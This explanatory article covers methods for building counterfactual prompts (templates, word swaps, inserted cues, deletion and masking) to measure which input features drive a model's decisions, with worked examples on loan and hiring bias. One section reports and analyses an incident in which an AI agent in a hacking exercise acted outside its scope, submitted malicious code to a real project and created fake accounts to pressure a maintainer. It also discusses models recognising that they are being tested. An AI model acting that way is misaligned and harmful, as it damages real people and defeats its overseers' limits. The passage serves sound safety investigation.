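# Building counterfactual prompts automatically to find which input features drive a model's decisions

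## What a counterfactual prompt measures

A counterfactual prompt is a copy of a prompt in which one feature is removed or changed and, ideally, everything else stays the same. Researchers run the model on both versions and compare the answers. If only that feature changed, they can attribute a difference in the answers to it. Field experiments on hiring used a similar method earlier. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés under names typical of Black or white Americans, and the résumés with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks. Such experiments are easier to run on a language model than on employers, because a researcher can give the model the same application thousands of times and change one detail each time.

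*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) gives a typical case. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, was instructed to act as a loan officer and approve or reject applications. It received two versions of an application from a fictional applicant, Miguel Garcia, with identical finances. Adding one sentence about religious affiliation changed the model's decision. Its written reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one case and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, and never cited religion. Here the prompt is the application and its instructions, the decision is approval or rejection, the target feature (the property whose influence the researchers want to measure) is the applicant's religion, and the edit is the addition of the sentence.

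### From one prompt to many

Statisticians describe such comparisons in terms of potential outcomes, the results that one case would have under each of two conditions. Count an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0. Let Yᵢ(1) be the decision on application i with the sentence and Yᵢ(0) the decision without it. The effect on that single application is

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0),

which equals +1 if the sentence turns a rejection into an approval, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if the decision stays put. The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over a population of applications:

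ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

For a sample of n applications, add up the single effects and divide by n.

In medicine, nobody observes both terms, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. This obstacle is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference, including in *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), which applies the same formula to reward models (models that score answers, often as part of training other models). The problem is smaller with a language model, because a researcher can run the model on both texts. But a dataset holds each application either with the sentence or without it, so somebody has to write the other version, which may differ in more than the sentence.

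An average can also hide a good deal. Take ten invented applications, five of which contained the sentence to begin with:

| Application | Sentence in the original? | Decision with sentence | Decision without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | approve | reject | +1 |
| 2 | yes | approve | reject | +1 |
| 3 | no | reject | approve | −1 |
| 4 | no | reject | approve | −1 |
| 5 | yes | approve | approve | 0 |
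| 6 | yes | approve | approve | 0 |
| 7 | no | approve | approve | 0 |
| 8 | no | approve | approve | 0 |
| 9 | yes | reject | reject | 0 |
| 10 | no | reject | reject | 0 |

The model approves six of the ten applications with the sentence and six without it, so the average treatment effect is zero. But the sentence changes the decision in four of the ten cases, two in each direction, which gives a flip rate of 40%. An auditor who reported only the average would conclude that religion had no effect on the decisions.

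Arcuschin and colleagues count the flips in each direction separately and report a bias only if the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. Their effect size is the difference between the two approval rates, which equals the flips towards approval minus the flips away from it, divided by n. They would report no bias in a model that behaved as in the table. That is reasonable given their definition of bias as a systematic push in one direction, but it leaves open whether the feature matters at all.

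In the table, the average effect is +0.4 over the five applications that originally had the sentence and −0.4 over the other five. Reber and colleagues call these the average effects on the treated and on the untreated, and see no reason to expect them to be equal. A researcher who only deletes the feature from texts that have it estimates the effect on the treated, while one who only inserts it into texts that lack it estimates the effect on the untreated.

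Averages can mislead about individuals, even within a narrow group. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that doctors may recommend a treatment because its average effect on similar patients is positive, even though it harms some of them. The paper suggests also looking at the harm rate, which is the share of cases that the treatment makes worse. The harm rate for the sentence in the table is 20%.

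### When the answer changes from run to run

The table gives each application one fixed decision under each condition, but language models in ordinary use pick each word, or piece of a word, at random from weighted candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely ones. The output is more or less fixed at temperature zero, but at 0.7, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, the same application can be approved on one run and rejected on the next.

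Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that running a system again with the same input might produce the change a researcher is looking for, so a single changed output doesn't show that editing the prompt caused it. They asked GPT-2, an early language model, 100 times to "Create a horrible short story about a dog" and scored the sentiment of each story. Most stories were negative, but some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average score rose above zero, though many stories were still negative. Comparing one story from each prompt would not have revealed this shift in the average.

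So the answer has to be treated as a probability. If pᵢ(1) and pᵢ(0) are the probabilities that the model approves application i with and without the sentence, the effect on that application is pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0). The formula for the average treatment effect stays the same. But the flip rate can miss real changes if researchers compute it from the most likely answer alone. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) observe in *Compared to What?* that a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real change. The flip rate would not count it, because "yes" is still the more likely answer.

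If researchers instead draw one answer from each version, flips appear whether or not the feature has any effect. The chance that the two answers disagree is

p(1)[1 − p(0)] + p(0)[1 − p(1)].

If the model approves an application 70% of the time with or without the sentence, the two responses, one per version, will differ in 42% of trials even though the sentence has no effect. If the sentence instead raises the chance of approval from 70% to 90%, the disagreement rate falls to 34%, because responses to the version with the sentence vary less. A flip in one pair of samples therefore shows only that the model doesn't always give the same answer to both texts, and the absence of a flip rules out very little. The Garcia pair alone does not show that religion changed the decision on his application. The tally over 2,500 applications is stronger evidence because chance flips in the two directions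 tend to cancel, so one response per version is enough to estimate an average effect.

Claims about a single prompt need repeated runs. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes ten runs on the original prompt and ten on each copy that lacks one segment, and it keeps only prompts for which the same answer appears in at least 70% of the original runs. This filter keeps sampling noise out of the labels, but it also removes prompts on which the model's answers are more evenly split, where a small change to the input is probably most likely to change the answer.

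*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer runs. The researchers give a model a question together with a piece of outside information, such as a user's suggested answer, and then sample four answers without that information. If the model gave the suggested answer with the information, the information counts as influential when at most one of the four other runs produces the same answer, and as non-influential when at least three do. If exactly two do, the case gets no label. The rule works well in clear cases. If the model would give the answer 95% of the time without the information, the rule correctly returns "non-influential" about 99% of the time. At 50%, it returns "influential" in 31% of cases, "non-influential" in another 31%, and no label in the rest.

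More runs give more precise estimates of the probabilities, but they can't show whether this particular approval would have been a rejection. If the chance of approval is 50% with the sentence and 50% without it, the sentence might change the outcome of every run or of none. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves more generally that two causal models can agree exactly on the distribution of outcomes under every action and still disagree about what would have happened in a given case.

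Some researchers hold the randomness fixed. Chatzi and colleagues, and separately Ravfogel and colleagues, work out which random draws could have produced the original answer and reuse them on the edited prompt. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that this requires access to the sampling process, which most commercial models do not offer, and that it favours counterfactual answers close to the original, which is a problem when the goal is to find changes. Beckers would instead run the model on the edited prompt as many times as needed to estimate the probabilities. That seems sufficient for measuring a feature's influence, since the average treatment effect depends only on those probabilities.

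### What "without the feature" means

"Remove the applicant's religion" could mean deleting the sentence that mentions it, replacing a minority religion with a majority one, or writing that the applicant prefers not to say. Suppose a model approves 70% of applications that mention a Hindu affiliation, 66% of those that mention a Christian one and 60% of those that mention none. Deleting the Hindu affiliation then gives an effect of ten percentage points, and replacing it with a Christian one gives an effect of four. Both figures are correct, but the larger one includes the effect of mentioning any religion at all.

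Published studies use more than one of these contrasts, sometimes within the same set of experiments. Arcuschin and colleagues use "removal" of a category such as gender to mean moving the text towards the opposite class, so a male applicant becomes female, but for Spanish fluency they use it to mean deleting every mention of the language. Yang and colleagues test swapping a patient's gender and deleting all gender markers as separate edits. Masking differs from both because it replaces the words with a blank, which indicates that something was there.

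The measured effect also depends on which two texts a researcher compares. One of the loan study's companion experiments, on hiring, starts from a résumé headed "Geoffrey Sullivan (He/him)" and produces a version for Keisha Sullivan and another for Emily Sullivan, both "She/her". Comparing the Keisha and Emily versions isolates the racial association of the name, but comparing either with the original also brings in gender.

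Even a well-chosen contrast has to be put into particular words, and the model may react differently to different wordings. In the hiring experiment, some edits signal gender with pronouns, others with first names and others with phrases such as "male Director". Yang and colleagues conclude that every edit is a compound treatment, because it changes both the intended feature and the wording that conveys it. They therefore compare each edit's effect with that of harmless edits such as paraphrases.

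### A different task: the smallest change that flips a decision

The word "counterfactual" has a second use in this field that is easy to confuse with the first. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining an automated decision by the smallest change that would have led to the result a person wanted. A case study from the REF, the British assessment of university research, gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been approved with £45,000.

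That search fixes the outcome and looks for an input that produces it. To measure a feature's influence, we instead choose the feature, change it, and record the result, even when nothing changes. The two methods can give different answers. For one applicant, the smallest change that leads to approval may be a change in income, while religion shifts approval rates by several points across the whole population. A search for the smallest change will miss religion whenever its effect is too small to change that applicant's outcome.

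The search also usually has more than one solution. Goethals and colleagues adapted it to language models by masking words until a score, averaged over repeated runs, crossed a chosen threshold. For headlines that led the models to write right-leaning news stories, they found an average of about three sets of words per prompt whose masking was enough to cross the threshold for one model, and nearly five for another, with a cap of five. A different threshold can change the explanation or leave none.

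### Dependence and mechanism

If changing a feature changes the output, the answer depends on that feature, but this doesn't show how the model computed the answer. Zhou and colleagues state that, under their definition, a suggestion that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway is non-influential, however the model used it internally.

Removing one feature at a time can also miss real causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would break it. The bottle still breaks if you take away either rock, so by this test neither one was a cause. Mueller writes about components inside neural networks, and as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this exact kind of redundancy in a large language model, but the same logic applies to text. An application might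 state a Hindu affiliation in one line and mention volunteering at a temple in another. Deleting either line could leave the decision unchanged when deleting both would alter it. This is probably common in prompts, because writers repeat themselves. Part of Mueller's remedy is to add causes as well as remove them, which here means inserting the statement of Hindu affiliation into an application with no other sign of religion.

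Mueller also warns against assuming that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it. Similarly, a sentence about religion might change a model's written reasoning, and the reasoning might determine the decision, even though the decision is the same with or without the sentence.

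### Producing the second text

Researchers edit prompts in three main ways to see how the model's output changes. They can fill in a template or swap predefined words, which includes inserting a cue such as a user's opinion. They can delete or mask part of the text. Or they can have another language model, the rewriter, produce a version that differs in the target feature.

Counterfactual prompts have two recurring faults. A confounded edit changes something besides the intended feature that could explain the new answer. For example, a generator that was supposed to vary only the prestige of a candidate's school replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. An off-distribution input is a text so unlike the model's training data that the response may reflect its oddness. Miguel Garcia's application is slightly off-distribution because the generator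 gave a man with a Hispanic name a Hindu affiliation, a pairing that Arcuschin and colleagues describe as unlikely.

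## Editing prompts with templates, word swaps and inserted cues

The simplest way to make a counterfactual prompt is to edit the text with a fixed rule, such as filling a blank in a template. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024, later retitled *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses*), Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues used templates such as "It was a splendid show of [race] heritage." A program fills the blank with "Asian", "Hispanic", "White" and so on, and the model labels each sentence positive, neutral or negative. The correct label is always "positive", so any difference in labels between groups counts as bias.

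A word swap replaces each listed word in an existing text with its partner. For example, a medical question might begin "A 45-year-old man comes to the clinic with chest pain. He takes no medication, and his father had a heart attack at 50." With the pairs man/woman, he/she and his/her, it becomes "A 45-year-old woman comes to the clinic with chest pain. She takes no medication, and her father had a heart attack at 50." The list must exclude father/mother, because that swap would change the family history as well as the patient's gender.

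The third rule inserts a cue, a piece of text meant to sway the answer. Suppose the original prompt is "Today is 3 March 2021. What was the date a week ago? (A) 24 February (B) 25 February (C) 26 February (D) 10 March". The edited prompt begins with an added sentence: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (B)." In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added this sentence to 2,116 multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option, and ran each question with and without it.

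All three rules take little code or computation to apply. A hundred templates and six groups, for example, give 600 prompts, and the only substantial computation is running the model on them. Anyone with the templates and word lists can regenerate the same prompts. The researcher also knows exactly which words changed, without having to trust another model's rewriting. But Yang and colleagues call even a one-word swap a compound treatment, since it can also shift word frequencies and grammatical relations.

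### Swaps that leave the rest of the text behind

Word lists go wrong when other parts of the text depend on the swapped word. For example, a record might read "Mr Reed, 61, came in with his wife. He had surgery for prostate cancer in 2019." The pairs above, plus Mr/Ms, turn it into "Ms Reed, 61, came in with her wife. She had surgery for prostate cancer in 2019." The patient is now a woman married to a woman, with a medical history that very few women have. If the model's diagnosis changes, either of those facts could explain it. Adding wife/husband to the list keeps the couple heterosexual, but then the spouse's gender changes too.

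Some swaps also introduce errors. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so a program must parse "The nurse handed her her chart" to produce "The nurse handed him his chart". A list that replaces Mark with Mary will turn "Mark the painful area" into "Mary the painful area". A "he" in a record may refer to the patient's son rather than the patient. A researcher can catch most of these errors by reading a sample of the edited prompts and adding exceptions, but long and varied texts need many. Even an error-free swap may show little about gender in particular, since Yang and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed a model's medical answers about as often as swapping gender did.

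Names cause a different problem, because they suggest more than gender. Few parents have named a daughter Mildred in recent decades, so replacing Daniel with Mildred also makes the applicant older. In Britain, replacing Rupert with Kelly probably lowers the applicant's apparent class. Suppose a model approves loans at these invented rates:

| Men's names | Approved | Women's names | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
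| Rupert | 70% | Arabella | 68% |
| Daniel | 64% | Emma | 63% |
| Gary | 60% | Kelly | 57% |
| Harold | 58% | Mildred | 56% |

The average difference between men and women is two percentage points. A researcher who tested only Rupert against Kelly would report thirteen points, and one who tested only Gary against Arabella would report a bias of eight points in favour of women. The remedy is to use many names for each gender, match them for age and class where birth records allow it, and report how much the results vary between names of the same gender. Yang and colleagues list a general version among the standard responses, which is to vary the wording that conveys a feature and check that the effect stays stable.

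### Templates unlike ordinary text

A grammatical template can still be a poor test. Kohankhaki and colleagues compared six groups (American Indian, Asian, African American, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White) using three sets of templates. The first set contained sentences like the one about heritage. The second contained neutral job descriptions with a race added, such as "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." The third contained short statements about a person of a given race, some of them insulting.

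They trained eleven models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, to classify sentiment on a separate set of 11,855 sentences, then ran them on the templates. For each group, they calculated how often a model wrongly labelled a positive or neutral sentence negative, and subtracted the average rate across all six groups. They did the same for sentences wrongly labelled positive. If a model is biased against a group, the first difference should be above zero and the second below zero.

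White people were one of the groups with this pattern. On the first set of templates, most models wrongly labelled sentences about White people negative significantly more often than average, and all of them wrongly labelled these sentences positive significantly less often. On the job descriptions, where every correct label is neutral, every model again wrongly labelled sentences about White people positive less often than average. The gaps were similar but smaller on the third set. Sentences about African Americans often showed the same pattern.

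Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are prejudiced against white people. They suggest that the cause is markedness, in linguistics the habit of stating a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. American writers often mention that a president or a cartoonist is Black but seldom mention that one is white. "White cartoonist" is therefore rarer than "Black cartoonist" in the text that models learn from, and the model may err because the phrase is unusual. The template treats the two versions of the prompt identically, although one is less typical of the training text.

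Kohankhaki and colleagues also asked four models for the label directly, without the sentiment training, to check whether that training had produced the pattern. The same pattern appeared with wider margins of error, which suggests that it came from the models' original training. Markedness alone can't explain the pattern, though, because sentences about African Americans showed similar gaps, and African Americans are not an unstated default. Another possibility is that people often name either race explicitly when they write about racial conflict, and the models associate both words with negative text. The researchers call their markedness explanation a hypothesis and leave further tests to later work. A useful test would add a version with no race at all, such as "It was a splendid show of heritage." If the model labels that sentence correctly and the White version wrongly, the explicit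 mention of race caused the error.

They measure each group's gap from the average across groups, so an error in one group can also spread to the others. Suppose a model mislabels 10% of sentences for five groups, and the oddness of "White" raises the rate for the sixth to 22%. The average is now 12%, so the White gap is +10 points and every other gap is −2. The model seems to favour the other five groups, even though its treatment of them hasn't changed. Comparing only Black and White versions would also be risky, because the difference could be close to zero if a real bias raised the errors on one and unusual phrasing raised them on the other.

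It is uncertain how well these results apply to current models. Averaged over the three sets of templates, the rate of wrongly negative labels differed between the most and least affected groups by 20.7 percentage points for Llama-2-13B but only 2.0 for Llama-3-8B, one of the newest models in the study. Kohankhaki and colleagues take this as a small sign that newer models are less affected. Accuracy may explain much of the contrast between models, because a model that makes few mistakes has little room for differences between groups. Among the ten models with a published accuracy on the first set, the four least accurate also had the four largest differences.

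Kohankhaki and colleagues would prefer to identify groups from metadata or from how writers describe themselves, instead of adding a mention of race to the text. This avoids unnatural sentences but loses the main advantage of a counterfactual prompt, because texts by different people differ in many other ways.

### What a cue changes besides the suggestion

Inserted cues avoid most of these problems because the original prompt stays intact. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the sentence about the expert raised the share of answers that matched the named wrong option by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B. Without the cue, these models already chose that option about 22% of the time, partly because they tend to prefer early options. The comparison run is therefore necessary, because the raw share of about 90% would overstate the cue's influence.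 Eftekharizadeh calls the increase a flip rate, but it is an average treatment effect. The figures are high by design, because Eftekharizadeh tried several kinds of cue and kept the one with the strongest effect.

Removing the cue changes several things at once, including the mention of an expert, the named option and the prompt's length. To isolate the effect of the named option, a researcher can replace the cue with a neutral sentence of the same length. Eftekharizadeh used a sentence in which the expert "did not conclude what the answer is" in a later experiment, which copied the model's internal activity from one run into another. In an earlier version of that experiment, the difference in length alone had produced an effect that looked genuine. A cue naming a nonexistent option had an effect ten times as large as the real cue's, which suggests that off-distribution inputs can strongly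 disturb a measurement.

Eftekharizadeh's experiment on explanations has a more serious confound. It tests whether a model that explains an answer draws on the cue that caused it or makes up a plausible reason from the answer alone. In every condition the prompt presents the same answer, say (B), and asks "Why did you choose (B)? Because". In one version the cue says an expert recommends (B), and in the other it says the expert recommends another wrong option, (C). Switching the cue therefore changes both which option the expert recommends and whether the expert agrees with the answer that the model has to explain. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that this design can't separate the two. This matters most for Llama-3.2-1B, the only one of four models to pass the study's test for an influence of the cue on the explanation. The comparison with and without the cue isn't affected, because there the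 model chooses its own answer.

A design that varies both the cue and the answer can separate them. Suppose a researcher records how often the explanation mentions the expert, and gets these invented results:

| | Explaining (B) | Explaining (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert recommends (B) | 2% | 12% |
| Expert recommends (C) | 12% | 2% |

Let *i* be the effect of the expert naming (C) instead of (B), and *g* the effect of the expert agreeing with the answer. If the two effects add up, switching the cue from (B) to (C) changes the result by *i* − *g* when the model explains (B), because the expert no longer agrees, and by *i* + *g* when it explains (C), because the expert now agrees. Here the two changes are +10 and −10 points. Their average gives *i* = 0, and subtracting the first from the second and halving the result gives *g* = −10. The model mentions the expert more often when the expert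 disagrees, and which option the expert names makes no difference. With only the first column, a researcher might have taken the ten points as evidence that the explanation depends on which option the cue named.

A third wrong option provides a check. If the model explains (B) while the expert recommends first (C) and then (D), the expert disagrees both times, so any remaining difference comes from which option the expert names. The drawback of the full design is more artificial prompts, because it more often asks the model to justify an answer it would not have chosen. Eftekharizadeh notes that this differs from asking a model about its own choice. Researchers who train models to report the influence of cues face the same confound if their examples always pair a cue with an answer that agrees with it.

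### Editing the facts in an agent's record

The same method works on much longer prompts, but people have to write those edits by hand. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. During the attack the model called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

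*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that mistaken belief explained the attack by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated the outside world's responses. Some of the 16 edits stated that the model was on the live public internet, that the maintainers' accounts were older than the exercise, or that the attack would affect real people. Others stated that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets, or that the attack would not help to complete the task. One removed the low download counts that the model had cited as a sign that the project was fake.

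The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine edit levels, from no edits to all 16, choosing the edits at random for the levels in between. The attack rate did not change. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when the researchers separately asked it about the same situation, about four edits on average were enough for it to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and harmful.

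Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. They understandably emphasise those three runs, since the instruction was explicit. But the fall from 25 to 3 also shows that the summary could change the model's behaviour, so the earlier lack of change doesn't mean that the model ignored the text. The other edits had already stated that the maintainers were real and outside the exercise, which the new section repeated, so the direct order probably made the difference.

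Like word swaps, the edits left behind text that no longer fitted. The edited summary listed the maintainers as out of scope, but its next steps still included ways to attack them. In some runs, the model may have continued because it was following the plan in its own notes, not because it disregarded the facts. Rewriting the plan would have removed the contradiction, but it would also have removed a reason to attack, so the edit would have changed more than the facts.

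The version with no edits also differed from the original. Järviniemi and colleagues had replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones in every condition, so their comparison can't measure how much that wording influenced the model. Because they report results by the number of edits, it is unclear which facts changed the model's answers.

Models' remarks about being tested make the replay harder to interpret. In the original run, the model wrongly treated a real maintainer as simulated. In the replay, a simulator produced every response, although the summary described everything as real. A model that noticed this would be right to doubt the summary. The edit would then change the text without changing what the model took to be true. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of their main analysis of the replay. In a separate set of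 100 simulated scenarios, Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 9% of the replays, so the problem is probably much smaller for the main result.

A model may attack more readily than it would in reality if it thinks its targets are simulated, or hold back if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, in none. But the later Anthropic models also recognised the test more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better alignment.

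Discarding runs in which a model mentions a simulation could introduce a new bias. As its attack went on, Mythos 5 claimed more and more often, when asked, that the maintainer was simulated. A model that reviewed the 25 runs found that in 18 of them the new evidence pointed away from that conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. If they are right, such remarks result partly from the decision to attack, and discarding those runs would selectively remove attacks from the data.

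### When a template is enough

A template is enough if someone writing the prompt from scratch with the other value would have written the same text outside the blank. "Number of dependants: 2" on a loan form meets this condition as long as nothing else on the form mentions children. "A White cartoonist" does not, because most writers would leave out the race. Reading a few dozen completed prompts is usually enough to tell whether a template meets the condition. An inserted cue meets it easily when the outcome is the model's own answer, if people might really include such a sentence. Even when the condition is met, the result applies only to prompts of that kind, so a bias found in one-sentence templates is weak evidence about how the model handles a two-page application.

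## Deleting or masking text without breaking the prompt

Deletion needs no template or word list, so it works on any prompt. A researcher removes part of the text and records how the output changes. This is called ablation. The change from removing one part and keeping the rest is that part's leave-one-out value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) counts 26 explanation methods based on removal. Researchers still have to decide what replaces the removed text, and that choice can change the result.

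Suppose a loan application contains the sentence "The applicant has never missed a payment", and a researcher wants to know how much "never" matters. There are five common ways to remove it:

| Method | What the model processes |
|---|---|
| Cut the word | The applicant has missed a payment. |
| Put a placeholder in its place | The applicant has ____ missed a payment. |
| Zero its embedding | The original sentence, with the numbers that represent "never" all set to zero |
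| Block attention to it | The original sentence, with "never" hidden from every other position |
| Fill the gap using another model | The applicant has rarely missed a payment. |

The placeholder can be a special mask token (a token is a word or piece of a word), a token for unknown words, or a neutral string. Another option is to zero the token's embedding, the list of numbers into which the model converts it. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens as it processes each one. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) describes blocking it so that no position can draw on the removed token. The block has to apply from the start, because any later word that had already drawn on a removed word such as "never" would pass its meaning on. Zeroing and blocking need access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

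Removing text from a prompt usually changes or adds information too. Cutting "never" turned a clean payment record into a bad one, and replacing it with other text adds a new claim about the applicant.

### How damaged text distorts the result

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier of film reviews on "It's also, clearly, great fun." The classifier gave its answer a probability of 97.9%, which fell to 89.0% when they replaced the second comma with a padding token, a filler normally used to make texts equal in length. The usual calculation attributes the whole drop of 8.9 percentage points to the comma, although the comma conveys nothing about the film. Their explanation is that breaking the sentence lowers the classifier's confidence, because neural networks tend to be less confident about inputs unlike their training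 data.

The two causes can be written separately. Let f(x) be the probability of the original answer on the full text, f(d) its probability on the damaged text, and f(n) its probability on a natural text that lacks the same information. Then

f(x) − f(d) = [f(x) − f(n)] + [f(n) − f(d)].

The first bracket is the effect of losing the information, and the second is the effect of damaging the prompt. Deletion measures only their sum. If the damage lowers the model's confidence, the second bracket is positive and the removed text looks more important than it was.

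Damage to an input can also push every answer in the same direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain-scan classifier that becomes more likely to answer "healthy" when parts of the image are blank, even if the tumour is still visible. Researchers call this missingness bias, and measure it by blanking random parts of many inputs and comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after. If blanking words made a loan model more likely to reject, almost any word blanked from an approved application would seem to have supported approval. In a rejected application, the bias could hide the effect of the words that caused the rejection.

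Deleting more text does more damage to the prompt. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that deleting one word lowered the accuracy of three text classifiers by one to five percentage points, and deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26. Some of that drop comes from losing information the classifiers needed rather than from broken text, so these figures are upper limits on the damage. They suggest that deleting a single word is often tolerable, at least for classifiers like these.

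### Averaging over plausible replacements

Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the word with many plausible alternatives and averaging the results:

P(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ_w P(w | x₋ᵢ) · P(y | x₋ᵢ, w).

Here x₋ᵢ is the text without its i-th word, w runs over the candidate replacements, and y is the answer under study. BERT, an early language model built to guess missing words, gives the probability of each replacement, and the model under study gives the probability of y with that replacement. The word's importance is the difference between the original result and this average, which Kim and colleagues express in log-odds. Words that human annotators had marked as neutral scored 0.053 on average under this method, compared with 0.175 when the researchers zeroed the word.

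The formula holds the rest of the text fixed and draws replacements that fit it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, contrast this with drawing replacements without regard to the rest, and note that the two agree only if the features are independent. Words in a sentence are never independent, and ignoring the context would produce strings such as "The applicant has Tuesday missed a payment", which brings back the problem of malformed input. *Explaining by Removing* argues that drawing replacements to fit the context is the only choice consistent with the standard rules of probability.

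But the context often gives the missing word away. Take these invented figures for the loan sentence:

| Replacement | Chance that the filler picks it | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| never | 90% | 80% |
| rarely | 6% | 60% |
| often | 4% | 20% |

The average approval rate is 76.4%, so "never" scores only 3.6 points, even though changing it to "often" would lower the approval rate by 60 points. The formula measures how much the word adds to what the rest of the text implies, which may be very little even when the model relies heavily on the word. For example, if an application also mentions volunteering at a Hindu temple, the filler would restore a deleted Hindu affiliation, and religion would seem not to matter.

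Pham and colleagues found this fault in practice. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives the word "hot" a probability of 99.97%, so its importance is always close to zero. The score stayed there when they randomised the classifier's final layer three times, so it did not depend on what the classifier had learned. Across three datasets, BERT predicted the missing word correctly about 49%, 60% and 65% of the time. This also weakens Kim and colleagues' comparison of neutral words, because commas and words like "to" are easy to predict, and the method would score them low however the classifier used them.

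Their other main evidence was circular. They replaced the highest-scoring words with BERT's suggestions and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. Pham and colleagues reproduced the result. When they deleted the words instead, averaging went from the best of four methods to the worst, and plain deletion became the best. Each test favoured the method that removed words the same way the test did. On four tests without this bias, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that averaging was better than deleting a single word, though filling the gaps helped on some tests when many words were missing at once.

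Leaving the original word out of the average is only a partial fix, because when BERT gives that word a probability of 99.97%, the alternatives are hardly plausible. Replacing whole sentences usually allows more variety but has the same problem. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes resampling single sentences in a model's reasoning and counting only the replacements that differ in meaning from the original. For a feature chosen in advance, it is simpler to pick the alternative deliberately, for example by comparing "never" with "often", or to have a rewriter pick it.

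### Training the model on incomplete text

Another approach is to train the model on incomplete text so that such inputs are no longer unusual. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the fullest early statement of the problem. They ask what determines a model's output on text unlike anything in its training. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop in confidence, and they reject the common claim that nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strange input was responsible.

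Suppose a BERT classifier is trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which the classifier never saw in that training. Its random starting weights and other arbitrary settings, rather than the training data, largely determine its output for that token. Every importance score depends on this output, so the scores partly reflect chance, although readers expect them to reflect what the model learned.

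To compare removal methods, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two tasks, judging film reviews and deciding how two sentences relate logically. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. Mask tokens and attention blocking reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on the film reviews, zeroing the embeddings reduced accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than masking did. With RoBERTa on the same reviews, deleting the tokens reduced it by up to 4.7 points more than attention blocking did. Averaging over plausible replacements was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method.

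That last result is odd, since filling the gaps produces the most fluent text. When most of a review is missing, the filler probably writes a different review, which the classifier then labels correctly. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how unusual the text is to the model, but accuracy also falls when the content changes.

They address this by adding a second copy of every training example, with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed and the correct label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it raised accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between removal methods. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short documents, they used random search to find the words whose removal lowered confidence most. The drop was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for the retrained ones. Part of the original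 drop therefore probably came from breaking the text rather than from removing evidence. But the retraining also rewarded models for keeping the right answer after the evidence was removed, which would shrink the drop too.

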